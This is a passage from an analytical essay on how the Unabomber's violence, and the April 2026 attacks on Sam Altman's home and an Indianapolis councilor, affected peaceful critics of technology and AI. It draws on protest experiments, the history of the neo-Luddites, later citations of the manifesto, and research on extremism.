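Kaczynski was radical in both his tactics and his demands, and he killed people, which none of the invented activists did. When a group's demands were radical, as his were, its radical tactics raised support for the moderates by only 0.05 points out of 7 on animal rights and 2.6 out of 100 on climate. When its demands were moderate, the gains were 0.42 and 5.1. Neither experiment could rule out chance as the reason for this difference, so the results are only weak evidence that radical demands reduce the benefit of radical tactics.

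Simpson and colleagues note that their method favored a contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, the bad impression of the extremists might spread to the moderates. They also suspect that moderates gain more if they distance themselves from the extremists, and less if opponents persuade the public that the groups belong together. Joy distanced himself somewhat from Kaczynski by condemning his crimes, but also linked himself to him somewhat by taking his argument seriously. Kurzweil's three levels of relinquishment set up a contrast that made Kurzweil look like the moderate.

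Extreme protest can also reduce support for a group while raising concern about its cause. In experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people felt less connected to extreme protesters and supported their group less. But in the more detailed experiment, they were also more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act on it, than people who had read about moderate protests. Kaczynski's manifesto could similarly have made readers worry about machines even if they despised him.

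The effect is less consistent outside the laboratory. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) classified 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments with a language model checked against human coders. They tracked opinions of Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized demonstrations, while the more radical Last Generation blocked roads. In the weeks after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future than coverage of that group alone would predict. So did comments at left-leaning outlets, while comments at right-leaning outlets became less favorable. The gains did not last over longer periods.

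Their work is not an experiment, since nobody assigned the protests at random, but it covers repeated exposure over months and commentators with a political interest in the outcome, both of which Simpson and colleagues had to leave out. It suggests that any help or harm the manifesto did to moderate critics in 1995 had probably faded by the time Joy published in 2000, unless something kept reminding people of the connection. Joy's essay itself reminded readers of it.

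The evidence on larger-scale violence is worse for moderates. *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, a study of Black Lives Matter activists, recounts the political scientist Omar Wasow's finding that violent protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 were followed by hostile press coverage and a shift of white voters toward the Republicans. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* cites an argument by Gunderson and Charles that property damage reduced support for climate policy and made repression easier. The Unabomber's case differs from both because he acted alone and in secret, with no movement that voters could punish.

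Research on AI protest has so far produced case histories. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects them, from the revolt of Google employees over a Pentagon contract to the activist Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike against Anthropic. These cases document what protesters did and how companies responded, but they cannot show what the public would have thought without the protests. Stop AI and PauseAI, two groups that campaign against advanced AI, both condemned violence after a reported threat to OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. If Simpson and colleagues are right, such distancing protects moderates.

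### An experiment on the passage itself

None of these experiments used Kaczynski's text. Joy's test on his friends did, but it had no comparison group. A proper version would be simple to run. Researchers would randomly assign readers to four groups and give them all paragraphs 172 to 174. One group would see no author, and each of the others would see a different name (Kurzweil, Ellul or Kaczynski) with a line explaining who he was.

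The experiment needs a group that sees no name, because comparing Kurzweil with Kaczynski alone could not show whether one name helped or the other hurt. Most people have never heard of Ellul, so using his name would show the effect of merely having an author with a respectable title. Neither he nor Kurzweil wrote the passage, so the experimenters would have to correct the false attribution afterward, as Cohen did with his invented reports.

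Readers would rate how strong the argument is, how far they agree with its conclusion, and how willing they would be to cite it under their own name. Cohen's results with students show why the first two need separate questions. The third matters most for the history of writing on AI risk. If Kaczynski's name lowered only the third rating, readers would be reluctant to mention him but would think no less of his argument. That result would be expected if later writers had borrowed the argument without citing him.

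The number of readers depends on how small an effect the experimenters want to catch. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where n is the number of readers in each group and d is the difference in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, counting differences in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For d = 0.2 the result is about 393.

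| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | Comparable result | Readers per group | Readers in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | What radical tactics cost the radical group in the animal rights experiment | 63 | 252 |
| 0.2 | A small effect, about a third of a point on a 7-point scale | 393 | 1,572 |
| 0.14 | What the moderate group gained in both experiments | 801 | 3,204 |

Three comparisons with the unnamed version would create three chances of a false positive. The strictest common correction for this raises the number of readers needed to detect d = 0.2 to about 524 per group, or 2,096 in all. Cohen's follow-up with 29 students was large enough to detect the effect he found, but a study of that size would detect a difference of 0.2 less than one time in ten.

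A fifth group could read the passage before learning that Kaczynski wrote it, the order both Kurzweil and Joy used. If Asch was right that an author's name changes how people interpret a passage, the name should matter less to people who have already interpreted it.

Finding suitable readers would be harder than finding enough of them, because members of the public rarely cite anything. The question about citing would have to go to people who publish on AI, and many of them would recognize the passage. Asking beforehand whether they knew it would reveal the experiment's purpose, so the experimenters would have to ask everyone at the end and report the results with and without those who did. They could also measure behavior, as Cohen did, by asking each participant to write a signed paragraph on the subject and counting how many named the source. If half would name an unobjectionable author,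 detecting a fall to 40 percent for a hated one would take about 390 people per group.

The public's answers would also reflect opinion in 2026 more than in 2000. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 62 percent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Many participants would therefore agree with much of the drift argument before reading it, so the author's reputation would probably influence them less than it influenced readers who first met the idea in Joy's essay.

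## How critics of technology fared after the violence of 1995 and 2026

The experience of peaceful critics of technology after the Unabomber's attacks is weaker evidence than an experiment, because there is no version of the 1990s without him for comparison. But these critics faced difficulties that no experimenter has measured, such as subpoenas, suspicion at work and advice from friends to keep Kaczynski's name out of a book. In April 2026, attacks on the homes of OpenAI's chief executive and an Indianapolis city councilman put critics of AI in a similar position.

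### Kirkpatrick Sale and the neo-Luddites

In BackStory's *The Terror of Technology*, Steven Jones, who wrote the history *Against Technology*, recalls that neo-Luddites made "a big splash" in the United States in the 1990s. The original Luddites used machines every day and objected to particular ones that threatened their jobs. Neo-Luddites were often office workers or academics. Some treated rejecting technology as a way of life, while others campaigned against capitalism or globalization.

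The critics' best-known spokesman was Kirkpatrick Sale, who smashed computers in front of audiences and published a history of the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, in 1995. That June, *Wired* printed an argument between Sale and its executive editor, Kevin Kelly. Sale therefore had a commercial publisher and a national audience before newspapers printed any of the manifesto.

In July, after seeing the manifesto, Kelly joked, "If I didn't know better, I'd say he sounds a lot like Kirkpatrick Sale." David Watson recorded the remark in the 1996 essay he signed Fulano. Watson's co-workers had also joked that he was the Unabomber. He never learned whether any of them meant it, but he knew the FBI's hotline had received at least 20,000 tips before Kaczynski's arrest.

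FBI agents brought Sale a copy of the manifesto, probably hoping he would spot clues. In September 1995 he argued in *The Nation* that the newspapers should print it, because it was too dull to win converts. He regretted its dullness, since he considered its main point, that industrialism had been a disaster for humanity, "absolutely crucial". He faulted the bomber for ignoring earlier critics of technology such as Ellul and Mumford. Five years later, Joy did not tell his readers that Ellul belonged to this tradition.

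Sale then did to others what Kelly had done to him, guessing that the greatest influence on the bomber was the *Fifth Estate*, the small anti-technology paper in Detroit that published Watson. Watson called it contemptible to speculate like this "with the cops standing by". The paper's staff found no evidence that the bomber had subscribed, and nothing like the manifesto among the manuscripts they had rejected. Fleming later used archival research to trace the manifesto's main ideas to Ellul, Morris and Seligman instead.

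Critics of technology did attract police attention. Watson reports that the FBI was harassing radical environmentalists on the West Coast and obtaining subpoenas for the membership records of the History of Science Society and the subscription lists of journals such as *Critical Sociology*. He was hostile to the FBI and thought it one of the biggest "lie machines" in memory, but the interest in historians of science fits the task force's theory that the bomber had studied the history of science. Investigators needed leads on a man who had killed three people, and they looked for them among people who read and wrote about technology.

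### What the attention was worth

The Unabomber also became a celebrity, though his argument gained hardly any supporters. Watson describes bumper stickers, sweatshirts and a Time Warner web page with a game called "Find the Unabomber". A group named Unapack ran a write-in campaign, with billboards, to make him president in 1996. Watson thought the jokes made the message meaningless, and he believed that few people had read more than excerpts of the manifesto.

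Some prominent people took the manifesto seriously. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, called the bomber a maniac who was asking valid questions. The journalist Robert Wright discussed the manifesto in an August 1995 *Time* essay on why modern life makes people unhappy, and described its author as "Exhibit A in his own argument".

Michael Weinstein, a political theorist at Purdue University, wrote in a newspaper article after Kaczynski's arrest that the manifesto was the most profound work of social theory he had read in the Clinton era. He had at first "studiously ignored" it because his profession teaches people to distrust ideas that circulate only because force is behind them. He read it after a student urged him to look at it and a colleague gave him a copy from the internet.

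Weinstein's reluctance is a clear example of stigma, though it was principled, because he objected to how the text had become known. He mentions no harm from changing his mind, though he points out that he had tenure. The note at the end of the article promotes two of his books as treating many of the same themes as the manifesto, so its writer did not expect the comparison to drive readers away.

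Weinstein complained that almost everyone who took the manifesto seriously read it as a defense of the wilderness. He valued its forecast that people would become manufactured products and then be replaced by something better engineered. Like Sale, he thought its praise of wild nature was propaganda, although Kaczynski's 1969 letter on wilderness management suggests otherwise. If Weinstein was right about the other readers, that would help explain why the manifesto's argument about machines received so little discussion before Kurzweil and Joy reprinted it.

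### Critics who would not simply condemn him

The critics brought some of the suspicion on themselves. John Zerzan, the anarchist writer from Oregon, thought that mailing bombs was too random to justify, but he praised the "courage and honor" of the man who sent them. Watson reminded him that most of the victims were little-known people, and called the campaign a pathetic one-man war that made it harder to believe in working together openly.

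Yet Watson also declined to condemn or condone the bomber, and thought he deserved a pardon. He described the last two people the bomber had killed, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray, as corporate bureaucrats reaping lavish benefits from the destruction of nature. A reader could fairly think worse of Watson for what he himself wrote, without relying on guilt by association.

Jones raises a different objection, to the idea of autonomous technology. If technology is a force outside human control, nobody has to take responsibility for it. And if the whole society is the enemy, a bomber can attack almost anyone with a distant connection to it and call the cause just. One such victim was Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer rental store.

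The idea that technology is autonomous does not lead to violence by itself, though the objection is right that the temptation is real. Ellul held the idea more strictly than Kaczynski did and rejected violence. To go from this idea to murder, a person also has to believe that people who work for the system are legitimate targets and that hurting them would help bring it down.

### Whether the critics were already marginal

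If critics of technology already had little influence before 1995, Kaczynski cannot have harmed them much. Watson thought they had little, writing that the bomber "stood in for a mass movement" that did not exist. Zerzan defended talking to The New York Times by saying that he wanted to break out of "our tiny ghetto". Both men belonged to the movement and had no obvious reason to understate its size.

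But critics could get published. Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, a large American publisher, had issued Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power* in 1970, and Sale's book came out in the same year as the manifesto. The critics lacked an organized following more than they lacked readers. Kaczynski's claim that he had to kill to be heard is therefore doubtful for critics of technology in general, though it may be true of his own essay, which Watson considered too long, badly written and confused even for the *Fifth Estate*.

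Decades later, Jones thought the term "neo-Luddite" had become less popular since the 1990s while the ideas behind it had become extremely widespread. As an example, he cited a journalist who tried and failed to remove Facebook, Google and Amazon from her life. The spread of these ideas suggests that the Unabomber did not discredit the critique of technology.

Kaczynski may have damaged the name "Luddite," but it was an insult long before his attacks. Americans in the late 1990s also had other reasons to ignore people who smashed computers, including plentiful jobs and the novelty of the internet. The label's decline over a decade is not enough evidence to separate these causes.

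Environmentalists faced a more deliberate attempt to link them to the murders. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American group that disputes mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's face on a billboard near Chicago with a caption in which he said he believed in global warming. Its staff evidently thought that his name could still discredit a belief 17 years after the manifesto. The billboard embarrassed Heartland's own supporters most. Heartland withdrew it within about a day, and several of its corporate sponsors left.

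In Germany, the journalist Mario Sixtus compared the Unabomber's remarks on technology with those in *Payback* (2009), a critical book about digital life by Frank Schirrmacher, one of the publishers of the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Schirrmacher's position shows that prominent critics of technology faced the comparison too. It was also an easy joke to make, because anyone who writes that people are adapting to machines will sound somewhat like Kaczynski.

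### Writers who cited him openly

In February 2009 Kevin Kelly, who had once mocked Sale by comparing him to the bomber, published an essay praising part of the manifesto. *The Unabomber Was Right* appeared on his website, The Technium, named after his word for all technology considered as a single system. Kelly thought Kaczynski was right about one thing, that "technology has its own agenda". He quoted the manifesto to show that the system expands for its own purposes and does not exist to satisfy human needs. But Kelly remained an enthusiast for technology, and he thought it was wrong to bomb the system because it gives people more freedom than they would have without it.

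Boing Boing (2009), a popular blog, recommended Kelly's essay as fascinating and immediately explained that he did not mean the murders were right. Its writer soon added another passage from Kelly and complained that many commenters had not bothered to read him. At least some readers had reacted only to the name or the headline.

A week later, MetaFilter users responded in the thread *lay around that shack, 'til the anarchy comes back* (2009). In one of the most popular comments, a user rejected the argument on its merits, pointing out that religion, poverty and disease had restricted people long before machines did. One person mostly agreed with Kaczynski, and another told him to send Kaczynski his own postal address. Someone else preferred a similar argument by the psychologist Susan Blackmore because she had made it "without the unabomber stuff". Another wished that Kelly had not apologized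 for Kaczynski. One commenter described a BBC documentary in which experts predicted that decisions would become so complex that only machines could make them. He noticed the similarity to Kaczynski's argument and found the idea hard to dispute.

These were a few dozen people who chose to comment, so their numbers are weak evidence. But they fit the division Kurzweil had predicted between people who see the argument as tainted and people who become more curious.

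Kelly used the material again in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). *What Tech Wants*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces Kelly's explanation. Kelly had read almost every book on the theory of technology and was "utterly dismayed" that a mass murderer had written one of the most astute analyses. A few friends and colleagues advised him not to mention the Unabomber, and some were deeply upset that he did. He kept the quotations partly because Kaczynski often stated the case for autonomous technology more briefly than he could.

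Kelly's account is the best available testimony that citing Kaczynski drew disapproval from friends. That disapproval did not stop a commercial publisher from printing long extracts, or Hanson from repeating some of Kelly's explanation to his own readers. Bostrom had drawn on Hanson's work about evolution and competition in 2002, so by 2010 someone whom writers on AI risk read had noticed the manifesto, though nothing suggests that Hanson passed its argument on to them.

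Kelly's choice also put Ellul at a disadvantage, because readers who learned of the idea of autonomous technology from Kelly's essay would associate it with Kaczynski. Kaczynski had borrowed the idea from Ellul, but the murders had made him the more famous of the two.

David Skrbina, a philosopher who taught at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, corresponded with Kaczynski and wrote the introduction to *Technological Slavery*. Skrbina (2010), in *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, names the three people Kaczynski killed and calls his tactics deplorable. He asks readers to separate the crimes from the argument, which he says should not be considered weaker because it came from a maximum-security cell. He complains that during the trial the press attacked Kaczynski's character "without a shred of meaningful discussion of his ideas".

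That was an exaggeration, since Sale, Wright, Watson, Weinstein and James Q. Wilson had all discussed them. Skrbina's claim is more plausible if he means scholars. As late as 2019, Moen claimed in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that nobody had subjected Kaczynski's ideas to careful philosophical criticism. Stigma could explain the delay, or it could be that philosophers seldom write about newspaper supplements and could read the same ideas in Ellul. Moen published his paper in *Bioethics*, a mainstream journal. He ended it by referring readers worried about technology to Bostrom and to Julian Savulescu, an ethicist known for defending the biological enhancement of human beings, which Kaczynski would have regarded as part of the disaster he blamed on technology.

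Skrbina asks his readers to separate Kaczynski from his argument, but he does not fully do so himself. He repeats Kaczynski's account of how hikers and the Forest Service closed in on his cabin, calls this a kind of war, and writes that Kaczynski "began to defend himself". Skrbina is referring to the years before the first bombing, but he adopts Kaczynski's view of himself as the injured party.

In *Zero to One* (2014), a book of advice for startup founders, the investor Peter Thiel called Kaczynski's methods crazy but drew on his idea of the power process. He adopted Kaczynski's division of goals into easy, hard and impossible ones. Kaczynski believed that modern society had left people too few hard goals they could reach by their own effort. Thiel answered that many hard problems remained and that entrepreneurs should solve them. When Kaczynski died in June 2023, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla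 and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that Kaczynski "might not be wrong" about the harm technology had done. Neither Thiel nor Musk visibly lost business or influence.

Kurzweil, Joy, Kelly, Thiel and Musk all made their careers in technology or in writing enthusiastically about it, so they could quote Kaczynski as an interesting opponent with little risk of being mistaken for his allies. Sale and Watson agreed with more of what he wrote, and had to explain how they differed from him before anyone asked. The stigma therefore fell hardest on people who shared his critique of technology.

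This pattern is based only on people who spoke up. Anyone who followed the advice Kelly rejected would have left Kaczynski out, and readers would not know about the omission.

### The far-right revival

The manifesto opens with a long attack on the psychology of the left, which attracted readers who cared little about machines. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on July 22, 2011, sent out a long document that day containing passages copied from Kaczynski without credit. He changed the complaints about "leftism" into complaints about cultural Marxism. The passages came from the part of the manifesto furthest from its argument that humans would drift into dependence on machines.

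Kaczynski later also gained admirers among eco-fascists, who combine racist politics with a wish to protect nature from the people they want to exclude. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, found hostility to technology in eco-fascist, eco-extremist and insurrectionary anarchist movements, according to GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Insurrectionary anarchists want to attack the state and industry now, without waiting for a mass movement. Eco-extremists fight civilization on behalf of wild nature. The three movements disagree about nearly everything else, but they all see technology as one vast machine that must be completely dismantled.

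Kaczynski rejected the far right's interest in him. In a short essay from 2020 he called eco-fascism "an aberrant branch of leftism", a severe insult coming from him, but this did not prevent the association. A critic of technology who quotes the manifesto now has to make clear that he supports neither murder nor racism, whereas Sale faced only the first suspicion. The revival also brought the manifesto new readers, though many of them came for its politics.

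### The attacks of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, a shooting damaged the front door of Indianapolis City-County Council member Ron Gibson's home. Gibson said the noise woke him and his eight-year-old son but that neither was physically harmed, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The attacker left a note with the words "NO DATA CENTERS". Days earlier, officials had approved a data center in Gibson's district that he supported, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Shooter fires at home of Indianapolis city-county councilor* (2026). Metrobloks, the company behind the project, called the violence unacceptable, and the FBI helped local police investigate.

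Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers around Indianapolis was already widespread and had never been violent. Gibson continued to support the data center after the attack. The first reports named no suspect, and people object to data centers because of their noise and their use of water and electricity, as well as AI, so the note is not enough to connect the attack to Kaczynski or to fears about AI in general.

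The other case is explicitly connected to AI. Early on April 10, an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco set an outside gate on fire. Security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" through AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the document included names and addresses of AI executives. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) adds that prosecutors say it encouraged others to continue his "work".

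Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on May 5 to attempted murder and attempted arson. These state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with destroying property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Their announcement, U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (2026), states that he is presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise.

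In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. Maxwell (2026) reports this in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, citing records the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. On July 8, a judge set August 19 as the date of the preliminary hearing, which determines whether the evidence justifies a trial.

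The alleged document is about extinction, whereas Kaczynski worried most about the loss of freedom, and thousands of people have written about extinction by AI independently of him. In 2026, police in Rome arrested a man who had reportedly taken inspiration from Kaczynski, which would be a more direct link than any that prosecutors in San Francisco have described.

### Who got the blame

Prosecutors treated the attack on Altman's home as planned and motivated by a cause, and San Francisco's district attorney called it targeted. The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis. On April 14 she called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), but the judge considered the suspect a danger to the public and kept him in custody. PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on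 OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* reports that Ward accused the authorities of fearmongering and of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. In July she told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

Kaczynski had pleaded guilty to keep his lawyers from making a similar argument about mental illness. Blaming the violence on illness protects other critics of AI, because it puts the cause in one man's mind. It can also make the fear of extinction sound like a symptom. That inference would be a mistake, because a mentally ill person can hold an opinion that healthy people share.

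Ward also told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. That statement may help him in court, but it does not help the campaigners who advocate those measures, because it describes him as one of them. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) made the same association more crudely, with "AI doomer" in its web address. Opponents use that nickname for anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, including professors and laboratory employees.

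In a blog post, Altman shared a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping it would arouse empathy. He suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him earlier that week might have contributed to the attack. But he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Joy had made a similar concession to Kaczynski in 2000, but surrounded it with several sentences of apology. Altman could make his without apology because he was agreeing with a fear that many people already had, and he did not have to credit the suspect with it.

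Other people blamed the industry. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported in July that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Such talk is a version of the idea of autonomous technology, told by people who benefit from the technology. Amodei had made a similar claim about powerful AI that January. To someone who believes that AI will kill everyone, the claim that it is inevitable implies that voting and protesting are useless. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the people who attack executives are the ones who took the industry's claims most seriously.

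| | After the manifesto | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Three dead and 23 injured over 17 years | No injuries in either attack |
| Where most of the public met the argument | In news about the bomber | In news about AI, years before the attacks |
| Signs of stigma | Comparisons of Sale and Watson to the bomber, demands for subscription lists, Weinstein's first refusal to read, the advice to Kelly | The "doomer" label, and the suspect's alleged writings as evidence in court |
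| Signs of attention | A mass printing of the text, Weinstein's praise, Kelly's essay | Altman's concession that the fear is justified, and articles on why people feel desperate |

The second row probably matters most. In 1995 the public encountered the argument and the murders together, so the bomber could define the cause for people who had never thought about it. By 2026 the public had already heard warnings about AI from scientists and from the companies themselves, so one suspect had much less power to define the cause. The poll taken six months after the attacks found that most Americans saw a high risk of losing the ability to decide things without AI. Concern might have grown further without the violence, but it had clearly not become disreputable.

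Altman's concession is also less significant than it seems, because he had warned about the dangers of AI long before anyone attacked his home. The attack gave those warnings a larger audience. Gibson continued to support the data center, so there is no sign that the violence in Indianapolis helped its cause.

### What researchers of extremism look for

Jordyn Abrams wrote the article citing Lubrano for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which publishes research on how extremists use the internet. She accepts that many people have legitimate grievances about what technology does to society. She calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism, and she separates extremists whose main aim is to destroy technology from those, such as neo-fascists, for whom hostility to it is one theme among several. She thinks social media can lead angry people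 toward violence in both cases.

Abrams's word "forefather" covers two claims. Some extremists have read Kaczynski and quote him. Others hold views that he "foreshadowed", as she also puts it, but may not have got them from him. Counting everyone who distrusts the whole technological system as his descendant would credit him with Ellul's work.

Abrams also cites a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Suppose 8 percent of people who fear technology support political violence in some circumstances, compared with 4 percent of everyone else. Fearful people would be twice as likely to support it, but 92 percent of them still would not. The association also doesn't show whether fear of technology makes people more willing to accept violence or whether something else, such as distrust of government, produces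 both. Supporting violence in a survey doesn't mean that someone would commit it.

Abrams repeats an account in which extremists see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another and reduce human beings to cogs. Mumford popularized the word "megamachine", and the idea that the parts depend on one another is Ellul's. A search for people with these beliefs would also find Mumford and Ellul, two of the most respected critics of technology in the twentieth century, along with Winner and most of their students. Extremists differ from them only in believing that people must destroy the machine, by force if necessary. Lubrano includes that belief in his definition, but a hurried police analyst or a content filter might leave it out.

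Peaceful opponents of AI therefore have some reason to worry that the authorities will watch them. Suppose ten million Americans strongly oppose AI and ten of them would attack somebody. A method that identified nine of those ten and wrongly flagged only one peaceful person in a hundred would be far better than anything investigators are likely to have. It would still flag about 100,000 peaceful people, so fewer than one flagged person in 10,000 would be dangerous.

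Investigators do better when they start from specific evidence, such as a threat against a named person or a list of home addresses. Opinions were a poor guide in the 1990s too, and Kaczynski's family eventually led the FBI to him.
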